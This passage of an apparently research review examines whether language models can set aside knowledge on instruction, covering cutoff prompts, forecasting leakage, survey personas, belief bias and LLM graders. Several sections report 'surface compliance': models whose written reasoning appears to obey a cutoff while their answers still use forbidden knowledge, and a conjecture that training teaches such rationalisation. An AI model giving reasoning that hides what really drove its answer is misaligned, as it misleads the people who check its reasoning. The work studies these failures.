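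They compared these methods with asking the model to think step by step. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates. For the causal questions, strict scoring accepts only the answer that fits the cutoff, while loose scoring accepts any answer except the one that is correct without a cutoff.

| Prompt | Direct facts | Causal, strict | Causal, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cutoff instruction | 0.647 | 0.505 | 0.567 |
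| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.710 | 0.251 | 0.286 |
| With Self-Recall | 0.735 | 0.646 | 0.772 |
| With Question-Recall | 0.685 | 0.551 | 0.594 |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 0.743 | 0.664 | 0.740 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4o's strict score on causal questions from 0.51 to 0.25, while the two recall steps together raised it to 0.66. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with reasoning and rose to 0.59 with both recall steps.

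Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning hurts because the model retrieves facts from after the cutoff, which then lead it to its usual answer. One of their examples asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched, with a cutoff of 2005. Reasoning step by step, the model wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and that the program launched in 2007, and then answered "2007". After restating its cutoff, it chose "Never launched". They think that restating the cutoff makes it the model's own stated position instead of an outside order, so the model is more likely to still follow it when it answers. The dated facts are meant to help the model retrieve facts from the right period.

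This seems to conflict with the strong results of DeepSeek-R1 and o3. Perhaps a few sentences of reasoning are enough to retrieve the forbidden event but too few to work out what would have happened without it, whereas a model trained to reason at length can do both. The results for gpt-oss-120b, the third model in Asai and colleagues' study, fit this explanation. OpenAI trained the model to reason before answering, and asking it to reason step by step hardly changed its strict score (0.62 to 0.61). Neither study tested the explanation directly.

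With Self-Recall alone, GPT-4o abandoned its usual answer on 77% of causal questions but gave the expected new answer on only 65%. On the other 12% or so, it chose an option that was wrong with or without the cutoff. With both recall steps, that share was under 8%, so the combination seems better for testing explanations, even though Self-Recall alone changed more answers.

The set-up matters as much as the method. With the same instruction, GPT-4o abandoned its usual answer on 14% of causal questions in Gao and colleagues' study and 57% in Asai and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues offered two options per question, while Asai and colleagues offered four and removed any question that one of their models got wrong without a cutoff. An experimenter therefore can't use the success rate from either study and has to measure one on questions similar to their own.

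Suppose again that the answer has an even chance of depending on the cited fact and changes 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. If the instruction changes dependent answers at GPT-4o's loose rates, an unchanged answer lowers the estimated probability of dependence from 0.50 to 0.44 with step-by-step reasoning, 0.32 with the basic instruction, and 0.22 with both recall steps. A better prompt can therefore make a nearly uninformative test moderately informative.

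### Succeeding by using the forbidden fact

Asai and colleagues also collected 900 wars, battles and other historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. They set the cutoff between the year of the event and nine years earlier, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred, to which the right answer was "No". The basic instruction succeeded 72% of the time on average, and adding the two recall steps together raised this to 90%.

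Step-by-step reasoning helped on these questions, raising the average to 82%. This makes sense if the model recalls when the battle took place, notices that the date is too late, and answers "No". The model can get full marks here by using the knowledge it was told to ignore, whereas on a causal question that knowledge leads to the wrong answer.

In another example, the model was asked whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, with a cutoff of 2021. It began its reasoning by writing that the country's legislature had voted for this on June 9, 2021. It then wrote that its knowledge ended in 2020 and answered "No", the right answer under the cutoff. With one of the recall prompts, the model wrote that as of 2004 YouTube had not introduced a Partner Program. YouTube didn't exist in 2004, so a model without later information would not have recognised the name.

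Another weakness of the historical test is that "No" was the right answer at every cutoff in the reported results, so any change to the prompt that made the model more likely to answer "No" would have raised the score. Asking about the same battles with a cutoff *after* the event would reveal such a bias, because the answer should then be "Yes".

All of these scores measure whether the model gives a suitable answer. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts reduce leakage but can't guarantee true forgetting.

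### Remembering the economy

Numerical questions make it easier to detect what a model still knows, because a model that lacked the fact would rarely guess the right number. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it not to use any information from after 2010. They checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of 2.5%, which growth exceeded in about half of the quarters.

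In one version, the instruction appeared only in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that apply to a whole conversation, and it evidently had almost no effect. GPT-4o was right for 98% of the quarters after 2010, the same as for earlier ones. For quarters after its training data actually ended, it was right only 40% of the time.

When the user's message repeated the restriction, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters. It got nine of the other 13 right, a score that coin flips would match or beat about 13% of the time. Its average error on those 13 was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for the later quarters in the first version. Putting the restriction only in the user's message had a similar effect. So the position of an instruction can determine whether the model follows it.

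Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for the level of the S&P 500 share index on particular days, while forbidding it to use any knowledge from after the previous day. Its average error was only 0.81%, but it could have come that close without leakage, because the previous day's level was allowed and the index usually moves by less than 1% a day. The direction of the change is better evidence of leakage, because GPT-4o got it right 70% of the time under the restriction, compared with 81% without it and only 42% for days after its training data ended.

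The wording of the instruction also affects leakage. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) compares explicit bans, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", with scene-setting that sets the same boundary, such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The explicit bans consistently produced less leakage.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the scene-setting kind of instruction in a test with 2,226 dated facts about prices, interest rates and the US economy. The model had to pick a value and state whether it knew the outcome or was predicting it. For the main accuracy figures, they left out numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so that guessing would score about 27%.

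Telling GPT-5 to answer as of the end of the previous month cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was December 31, 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 and then "predicted" $55.51, which was exactly right. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also nearly stopped claiming knowledge without becoming less accurate, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed it slightly more often. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) also warns of this kind of surface compliance in forecasting. An explicit ban might have worked better, but Qian and colleagues didn't test one.

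### Can a drop in accuracy prove that the fact is gone?

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no one can show from a model's answers alone that a prompt of this kind works. They prove that the answer a model gives under such a prompt never determines the answer the same model would have given if its training had stopped at the cutoff. If the answer is correct, the model may have forecast well or remembered the outcome. If it is wrong, the prompt may have truly restricted the model, or the model may have used what it knows about the period to imitate a forecaster of the time.

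The proof allows no further assumptions. Taken literally, it would make suppression useless for finding out what an ignorant model would say. But Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves infer leakage from the 98% accuracy, on the assumption that honest forecasts would hardly ever be that good. Many answers together can expose leakage, but they can't prove its absence in the same way, because a model can make itself less accurate on purpose.

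An override test needs less than $Y^*$, because it only checks whether the botanical definition helped produce the "yes". But a changed answer is ambiguous in the same way, because a model told to ignore botany might use botany to work out which answer to avoid.

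## Does the stated reasoning show when forbidden knowledge was used?

A model's written reasoning can omit forbidden knowledge that the model used. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with forecasting questions. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned anything they had been told to ignore, but their forecasts were too accurate for models that had ignored it. An experimenter who can't tell from an answer whether a model used forbidden knowledge therefore can't rely on its reasoning to decide which runs to discard.

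### Simulated and true ignorance

Li and colleagues took 477 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and told nine models to answer using only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. For 201 of the questions, the outcome came before April 2024, the earliest end date of any model's training data. Every model's training data therefore probably included the outcome, and the models had to simulate ignorance. For the other 276, the outcome was supposed to come after all nine models' training data ended, so that no model could know it. If the instruction worked perfectly and the two sets were equally hard, the models should have done equally well on both.

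Each model gave a probability, which Li and colleagues scored with the Brier score:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25. The gap between simulated and true ignorance is the difference between the average scores with the instruction in place:

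$$\Delta = \bar{B}_{\text{later}} - \bar{B}_{\text{earlier}}$$

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. The same team's *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) reports a score of 0.108 for a model given documents that revealed the outcome, so remembering an outcome helped about as much as reading it. A score of 0.24 is barely better than always saying 50%, which is normal for models without access to news. In *ForecastGym* (2026), no current model beat a constant 50% without supplied evidence.

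The instruction closed 48% of the gap. The remaining gap averaged about 0.07 across the nine models and was significant in all of them. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, leaving 0.010, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. The business gap must therefore have been about 0.11 before the instruction, so the models did know many of those outcomes and largely stopped using them. Li and colleagues suspect that heavy news coverage makes knowledge of elections and wars harder to suppress. They didn't measure coverage, but *ExAnte* (2025), an earlier test of the same ability, also found more leakage where models had memorised more. If this is right, the botanical definition of fruit, which appears in many textbooks and quizzes, may be harder to suppress than an obscure fact.

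### Clean reasoning, informed forecasts

Li and colleagues also had the models reason step by step before forecasting. GPT-4o then checked the reasoning on the earlier questions for references to anything after January 2023 and for logical errors. It agreed with human judges 94% of the time on each check, on a sample of 36 pieces of reasoning. The table compares the three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) with the other six.

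| With the instruction | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when answering directly | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Gap when reasoning step by step | 0.097 | 0.067 |
| Reasoning with no forbidden reference | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Reasoning with no logical error | 99.4% | 96.7% |

Li and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning narrowed the gap, but it did so only when the models weren't told to ignore what they knew. In that case, reasoning made forecasts worse on outcomes the models knew and better on those they didn't. With the instruction, the gap was slightly wider when the models reasoned, so these results don't suggest that writing out the reasoning helps models ignore what they know.

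This is surface compliance in the reasoning itself. Reading what the model writes therefore can't confirm that an override instruction worked. For example, the reply "Yes. It is juicy and grows on a vine" is no evidence that the model has stopped using botany. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same point about forecasts, and *OracleProto* (2026) cites Li and colleagues as evidence that stating a past date can't reliably restore a model's past ignorance. Neither paper repeated the experiment.

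The published examples of reasoning are less convincing than the averages. One question was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100%, reasoning that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified membership. They approved Finland's membership in March 2023, after the cutoff, so the model used forbidden knowledge openly and a careful reader could have caught it.

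A better example is the question of whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough anchor, and then forecast 4%. The drop from the anchor could come from knowledge that the war continued or from ordinary pessimism about it, and the text doesn't show which. The evidence for hidden leakage comes from the scores over hundreds of questions, since no single piece of reasoning could establish it.

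### How little has to leak

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe leakage as a pull from the honest forecast towards the truth:

$$P = (1 - w)\,P_{\text{honest}} + w\,Y$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $w$ is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for full recall. The pull multiplies the error by $1 - w$, and therefore the Brier score by $(1 - w)^2$. A pull of 0.5 gives 75% of the reduction in Brier score that full recall would give.

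Applying the formula to Li and colleagues' averages suggests how small the leak could be. Suppose an honest forecaster would have scored 0.24 on the earlier questions. The models scored about 0.17 with the instruction, so $w$ would be 0.16, compared with about 0.32 without the instruction. A model whose honest forecast was 50% would then say 58% for events that happened and 42% for those that didn't. Sensible reasoning could easily justify either number, so readers would have little reason to object.

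The same average could also come from a different pattern. If the models fully recalled 30% of the outcomes and forecast the rest without remembering them, they would again score about 0.17. Since about 98% of the reasoning was clean, most of the forecasts based on recall would then come with explanations that hid it. Many explanations would therefore be false, whereas they would be only slightly incomplete if memory had just a small pull on the forecasts. Li and colleagues' averages don't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

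Knowing an outcome can pull a model's forecast only part of the way towards it. Zhang and Stadie showed this by training two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's versions also stated how the events turned out. With 64 such documents per question, that copy's forecasts moved towards the outcomes by an average of 14 percentage points, and its Brier score was 0.063 better than the other copy's. With one document per question, its Brier score was about 0.01 better. Neither copy was told to ignore the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a prompt suppresses stored knowledge.

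### Are the later questions simply harder?

Li and colleagues used human forecasters to check whether the gap arose because events in 2025 were harder to predict than events in 2023. Counting only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question, the Metaculus community averaged 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. Li and colleagues contrast this with a gap of 0.13 for the models, but that appears to be the gap without the instruction. With the instruction, the gap is about 0.07, still more than six times the human one. The models' score of 0.17 on the earlier questions is also suspicious, because it means that models supposedly limited to what was known in January 2023 beat people who could read the current news.

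But the comparison with human forecasters doesn't account for how far ahead the models had to predict. The models were told to use only what was known as of January 2023, so an obedient model would be predicting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and about two years or more on the later ones. It would probably do worse on the later ones for that reason alone.

Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. Li and colleagues used questions about the last quarter of 2024, which came after GPT-5.1's training data ended but mostly before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 compared with 0.21), so its lead on the 2024 questions isn't just due to better forecasting.

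The two models differ in more than whether the questions fall before or after their cutoffs, which Li and colleagues say is the only variable. The models come from different companies, with different training data and methods, and one may follow this kind of instruction better than the other. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and three months of events. It makes question difficulty an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't measure how much of the gap is due to leakage.

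Zhang and Stadie raise a more general objection to such comparisons. They scored five leading models on questions that all resolved after the models' training data ended, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. They attribute this to recency, since a model's knowledge of the situation becomes outdated after its cutoff. The largest gap is close to the 0.07 that remained in Li and colleagues' study.

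The objection weakens the claim that the models had memorised the outcomes more than the claim that they disobeyed. Using recent information is legitimate when the goal is to measure forecasting skill. But an instruction to know nothing after January 2023 rules out the polls and troop movements of 2024 as well as the results, so a model that used those polls or troop movements leaked even if it had never learned the outcomes.

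Finally, Li and colleagues argue that scores worsen suddenly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Any effect of recency should fade gradually, so a sudden jump suggests memorised outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared four models with models from other families and found no such jumps at the models' own cutoffs, though their test could detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the case. But when they compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts from earlier GPT-5 models, they found a jump of 0.078 at its official cutoff of December 2025.

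Official cutoffs are uncertain. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) estimated when each model's recall of market movements ended. For five of the seven models with an official cutoff date, recall ended three to eight months before that date, and for GPT-5.5 it ended in June 2025. Jia's questions covered different subjects from Zhang and Stadie's, so both results could be right, but it would be unwise to read much into exactly where a jump falls.

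The best support for Li and colleagues comes from questions that are nearly impossible to forecast. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date. The prices and economic figures it labelled as predictions were right 82% of the time for the period its knowledge covered. For later dates, they were right 39% of the time, not far above the 27% expected from guessing. Recency could hardly explain a difference that large. But the models answered with a single letter, so this result confirms that they kept using the knowledge and adds nothing about written reasoning. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge similarly persists in the ratings models give while playing someone who doesn't know the item.

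### What the written reasoning does reveal

Written reasoning sometimes shows that a model used forbidden knowledge. Jia gave models a month of US economic data with a false date and asked for investment ideas. The most affected models mentioned the false year in 86–100% of their responses and referred to recognisable events from that time in up to 77%. Many of the models also gave gloomier answers when the false date fell in a crisis, so the text revealed a real influence on their answers.

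Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tried to measure how much of an explanation depends on forbidden knowledge. They split each explanation into single claims and checked when each claim could first have been known. To find out how much a claim mattered, they reran the model with different subsets of the claims and averaged how far adding that one moved the forecast. This average is called the claim's Shapley value, $\phi_i$. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from forbidden claims:

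$$\text{leakage rate} = \frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ became known only after the cutoff and 0 otherwise. If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is forbidden, the rate is 30%.

On 1,942 general forecasting questions with a date instruction, the leak rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B. On questions whose outcomes the models couldn't have known, it was between 0.2% and 0.6%. So most of the reasoning was free of leaks here too. But Qwen's rate was higher on other tasks, and a reader would catch many of those leaks. The rate was 11.7% on Supreme Court cases, 26.0% when Qwen ranked shares by their returns during the COVID-19 crash, and 58.5% when it estimated basketball players' salaries.

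When Qwen reviewed its own reasoning on the share rankings to remove visible leaks, the leakage rate fell from 26.0% to 10.3% and its ranking score fell from 0.704 to 0.602, where a random ranking would average 0.5. The forbidden claims had evidently contributed to the score. On the general questions, the same review cut the leakage rate from 5.2% to 1.6%, but accuracy barely moved (80.5% to 79.9%). Either those claims had never mattered much or the model kept using the knowledge without writing it down. The leakage rate can't distinguish between these possibilities because it is based only on claims in the text, so an explanation with no forbidden claims scores 0% however the model reached its forecast.

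### Does training teach models to rationalise?

Li and colleagues suggest that the larger gaps in reasoning models come from reinforcement learning, in which companies train models by rewarding outputs that score well. If training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks obedient, the two goals conflict whenever the model remembers an answer it isn't supposed to use. They argue that models learn to earn both rewards by writing reasoning that appears to follow the instruction but leads to the remembered answer.

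Li and colleagues found only that three reasoning models had larger gaps than six other models, and that the three models' reasoning was about as free of forbidden references. The rest is conjecture, since they didn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, or track how a forecast formed during the reasoning. The grouping is also doubtful, because they count OpenAI's two gpt-oss models as non-reasoning even though OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train both to reason. A more capable model may also have memorised more outcomes, which would leave a larger gap even if it suppressed the same share of what it knew.

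The closest thing to a direct test is TEMPO, Zhang and Stadie's method for training models to respect a cutoff. During training, the model writes several responses to each question. If any response contains a claim from after the cutoff, the reward depends only on how few such claims each response contains. The model is rewarded for accuracy only when none of the responses contains such a claim. These are very nearly the two incentives that Li and colleagues worry about, and the models could have learned the outcomes of all the training questions.

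After training, only 0.6% to 3.7% of the claims in the two Qwen models' explanations came from after the cutoff. Their scores were 14% to 45% higher than the untrained models' scores on questions with unknown outcomes. Zhang and Stadie take this as confirmation that the trained models were really predicting from permitted evidence. But leakage that the explanations didn't show would produce the same pattern, and the scores being compared came from different questions, including only 26 about salaries.

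The share rankings are the hardest to accept as forecasts made without later knowledge. They cover the same COVID-19 period as the earlier study, in which Zhang, Chen and Stadie argued that a model that ranks these shares well is probably using later knowledge. After TEMPO training, both models still scored about 0.63, and about 2.5% of their claims leaked later knowledge. One model's score had fallen from 0.69, so training may have removed some of the influence of that knowledge as well as mentions of it. A clearer test would put both of the paired copies from Zhang and Stadie's other experiment through this training. If the copy that had read the outcomes still forecast better, its clean explanations would be leaving out something that influenced its forecasts.

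## Which biases remain when the model says it does not know?

A forecast can be suspiciously accurate because it can be compared with the outcome. Many of the answers that models explain are ratings or judgments, such as how useful a food supplement seems, that have no outcome to check against. Experiments on survey ratings, logical arguments and grading show that a model can deny knowing something, or be clearly told to disregard it, and still give answers biased towards it.

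### An invented twin

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate survey respondents. The prompt describes a person, or persona, and the model answers as that person would. The same model plays every persona, so one who has supposedly never heard of a product may still rate it using information in the model that the persona would not have.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a sentence in the prompt can prevent this. To suppress what the model knows about an item, they wrote that the model's persona had never heard of it, and then had the model rate the item from 1 to 7 in that role.

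Suppose the persona rates psyllium husk, a plant fibre sold as a supplement, as a 4. Nobody can say whether that is the right rating for someone who has never heard of it. The 4 could reflect a habit of choosing the middle of the scale, a guess based on the name, or knowledge of what the fibre does. Asking the persona whether it knows the item doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the same model answers that question too, and the prompt has just told it what to reply.

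Lee and colleagues gave each real item an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. The persona rates both under the same instruction. Its habits and its guesses from the name should affect both ratings about equally. There are no facts to know about the twin, so its rating approximates the one the real item would get if the persona were truly ignorant of it. If the two ratings differ, knowledge of the real item is the likely reason.

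A language model from outside the families under test and a program that recombines parts of words generated the twins. Of the 1,158 candidates, 697 were discarded because at least one model in the study answered that it recognised the name. The final set had 178 obscure real items, each with one twin, from six areas: supplements, skincare, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. The documented facts were favourable for 88 of the real items and unfavourable for 90.

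### Denials and ratings

In a separate check, Lee and colleagues asked the persona directly whether it knew each of 24 of the real items. When the prompt included the sentence about never having heard of the item, the persona never claimed to know it, across 96 questions to GPT-5.6 Sol and 96 to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

But across five models from OpenAI and Google, the personas still rated favourable real items 0.32 points above their twins, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.41. The gap was positive in every model, from 0.19 in GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Of the 88 items, 72 scored higher than their twins, so the gap didn't come from a few famous ones. This is another case of surface compliance, in which the model gives a short denial rather than a page of clean reasoning.

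In other runs, the prompt described an uninformed person but didn't mention the item. These personas claimed to recognise 14% of the favourable real items. When they said they didn't recognise the item, the gap was 0.39 if the recognition question came before the rating and 0.47 if it came after. Explicitly stating that the persona didn't know the item therefore reduced the gap only modestly, if at all.

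The remaining influence is small compared with the full effect of the models' knowledge. In the runs where the recognition question came last, an expert persona, free to use its knowledge, gave favourable items an average rating of 5.51. The uninformed personas gave the same items 3.89 and their twins 3.37. Playing an uninformed person moved the average rating about three quarters of the way from the expert's level to the twins'. This estimate is rough because an expert may differ from a novice in enthusiasm as well as knowledge.

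### Familiarity and content

A persona could rate a real item above its twin for two reasons. The model may recognise the name as that of a real thing, which makes it seem more trustworthy, or it may know something good about the item. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues compared favourable items with unfavourable ones. Familiarity should raise both, whereas the facts should raise one and lower the other. If $d_{\text{pos}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ are the average gaps between real items and their twins for favourable and unfavourable items, then:

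$$d_{\text{pos}} = F + S, \qquad d_{\text{neg}} = F - S$$

$$F = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} + d_{\text{neg}}}{2}, \qquad S = \frac{d_{\text{pos}} - d_{\text{neg}}}{2}$$

Here $F$ is the familiarity part and $S$ is the content part. For household chemicals, the personas rated favourable items 0.285 above their twins and unfavourable ones 0.565 below, which gives:

$$F = \frac{0.285 - 0.565}{2} = -0.140, \qquad S = \frac{0.285 + 0.565}{2} = 0.425$$

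So the personas' safety ratings mostly followed the documented facts about chemicals they had supposedly never heard of.

The figure of −0.140 is odd, because it implies that recognising a chemical's name makes it seem less safe. That is possible, but the calculation also assumes that a good fact raises a rating by as much as a bad fact lowers it. If a known hazard instead counts twice as much as a known benefit, so that $d_{\text{neg}} = F - 2S$, the same two measurements give a content part of 0.283 and a familiarity part of almost exactly zero. Lee and colleagues state the assumption of equal weighting, but their data can't test it. The sign of the −0.565 doesn't depend on that assumption.

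| Area | Favourable items | Unfavourable items | Familiarity part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

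For brands, the personas rated even companies with a bad record well above their twins. Lee and colleagues relate this to what the question asks. "How safe is this for use around the home?" is almost a direct question about a chemical's known hazard, while the brand question is about how likely the persona is to buy from a company, not about the company's record. A real company with a poor record may still seem a better choice than a name that belongs to no company.

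These opposite effects nearly cancel when one averages over all the unfavourable items. The average was −0.359 for the 32 household chemicals and food additives, about +0.17 for the 26 skincare items and supplements, and +0.438 for the 32 brands and organisations:

$$\frac{32 \times (-0.359) + 26 \times 0.17 + 32 \times 0.438}{90} \approx 0.08$$

The published average is +0.077, with an interval that includes zero. Anyone who saw only that number would conclude that the personas had ignored the bad facts. An override test could miss leakage in the same way if it averages the change in ratings over many kinds of question.

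Lee and colleagues grouped the areas by type of question only after seeing the near-zero average, so the explanation is a hypothesis. The areas also differ in their items, so testing the hypothesis would require asking both types of question about the same items.

### What the twins leave open

The comparison depends on how closely each item matches its twin. "Husk" is an ordinary word that suggests plant fibre, while "humb" suggests nothing. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk could reasonably use that clue, so part of the 0.32 may reflect inference from the name rather than leakage. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

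The invented names were meant to match the real ones in spelling and length, but they did so only partly. Across the full collection, the number of word pieces alone would distinguish the real name from the invented one in about 60% to 65% of random pairs, compared with 50% if the match were perfect. The invented names also hinted at whether an item was favourable. Without a persona, the models rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable items, although none of the twins exists. Comparing an item with its twin cancels out hints that both names carry equally, but does not fully remove a hint that is stronger in the real name.

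The screening is also weak because it removed names based on the models' own reports of recognising them, and the study shows that such reports are unreliable. Using several twins per item would help, since a single invented name may happen to sound pleasant or poisonous.

Finally, no human took the survey, so the experiment can't show how far the personas' ratings are from those of real uninformed people. It does show that the personas don't treat the real item like an unknown one, but people who know neither name might also prefer psyllium husk to Psyllyer humb.

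*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty as one of the hardest problems in simulating people, but doesn't measure it. The paper notes that models have trouble imitating someone who knows less than the model does, or who solves a problem by a typically human wrong method, which matters for software that simulates students. It proposes having a second model estimate how likely the simulated person is to know each fact. If the person probably wouldn't know it, the first model tries again with an added instruction not to use that fact. That instruction is also a form of suppression, so the fact could still influence the answer in the same way.

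### Valid or merely believable

Some instructions tell a model to disregard its sense of what is true and judge only whether an argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. The argument "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk." is valid, even though its first premise is false. The argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. Psychologists have documented it in people for decades, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies that found it in language models.

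Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, built a set of 1,800 problems called CounterLogic to measure this bias. Half of the arguments are valid, and half have true conclusions. They gave 11 models these problems and five existing sets, and told them to judge only whether the conclusion follows, "regardless of whether the premises themselves are factually true". On valid arguments, the models were right 72% of the time when the content agreed with what they knew and 58% when it didn't.

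The 14-point gap averages very different results. The gap, recalculated from the published scores, was about 27 points on a set of short syllogisms (arguments with two premises, like the one about whales) but only about 4 on CounterLogic itself. Those are the only two sets with labels for whether a conclusion is true. For the other four, Joishy and colleagues had the models judge that themselves. The gap also varied widely between models. On the syllogisms, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 88% to 28% and GPT-4o from 97% to 76%, while o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, scored 90% on both kinds.

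Joishy and colleagues also replaced the nouns with random strings of letters, so that conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable. The strings serve the same purpose as an invented twin. Accuracy was between the levels for believable and unbelievable conclusions, which suggests that background knowledge helps when it agrees with the logic and hurts when it doesn't.

Joishy and colleagues reduced the bias by first asking the model whether the conclusion was factually true and then, in a separate message, whether it followed from the premises. This halved the average gap to 7 points, and GPT-4o's accuracy on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions rose from 76% to nearly 100%. Putting both questions in one message gave no improvement. With separate messages, however, Llama-3.1-8B's overall accuracy on the syllogisms fell from 96% to 84%.

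This result seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's, where models that had already answered a question were less likely to accept a replacement fact. The results may differ because stating whether a conclusion is true doesn't commit the model to an answer on whether it follows from the premises. An experimenter could therefore have a model state how botanists classify tomatoes in one message and ask about the dessert definition in the next, but should check that this doesn't make the original answer harder to change.

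Newer models show much less belief bias, at least on short arguments. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agree with their accuracy when the two conflict. The average gap was 10.8 points, but it was under 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and gpt-oss-20b.

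Even the average gap of 10.8 points probably overstates the bias. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. The groups differ because half of the syllogisms use made-up words like "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of those syllogisms as unbelievable. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points, even though believability had no effect on its answers. Llama-3.2-3B, which had the largest measured gap (46.9 points), did reject most of the valid arguments. After adjusting for how readily each model accepts valid and invalid arguments in general, the average gap falls to about 4 points.

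Researchers are still working on the bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that uses 960 syllogisms and divides each system's accuracy by $1 + \ln(1 + \mathrm{CE})$, where CE measures how much the content affects the system's verdicts. But the strongest models now seem able to ignore what they believe when a short argument has a definite right answer. The GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models that rated psyllium husk are even newer, and what they knew still slightly affected their ratings. Perhaps a model can follow a clear standard of correctness instead of its beliefs, and a rating scale doesn't provide one. No study has compared the two kinds of task in the same models.

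### Judges that prefer their own answer

Researchers often use a language model to grade other models' answers. The grading model receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. Its decision should not depend on what it would have answered itself.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong one. If the reference and the candidate answer both name Lando Norris, the judge should mark the candidate correct, even if it would have answered differently. The table shows the accuracy of five judges on science questions. A random swap takes the wrong reference from another question with the same type of answer, while a plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer that GPT-5 wrote.

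| Judge | Correct reference, then random swap | Correct reference, then plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% / 36% | 92% / 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99% / 49% | 92% / 73% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99% / 85% | 99% / 96% |
| GPT-4o | 99% / 50% | 99% / 77% |
| GPT-5 | 98% / 95% | 99% / 98% |

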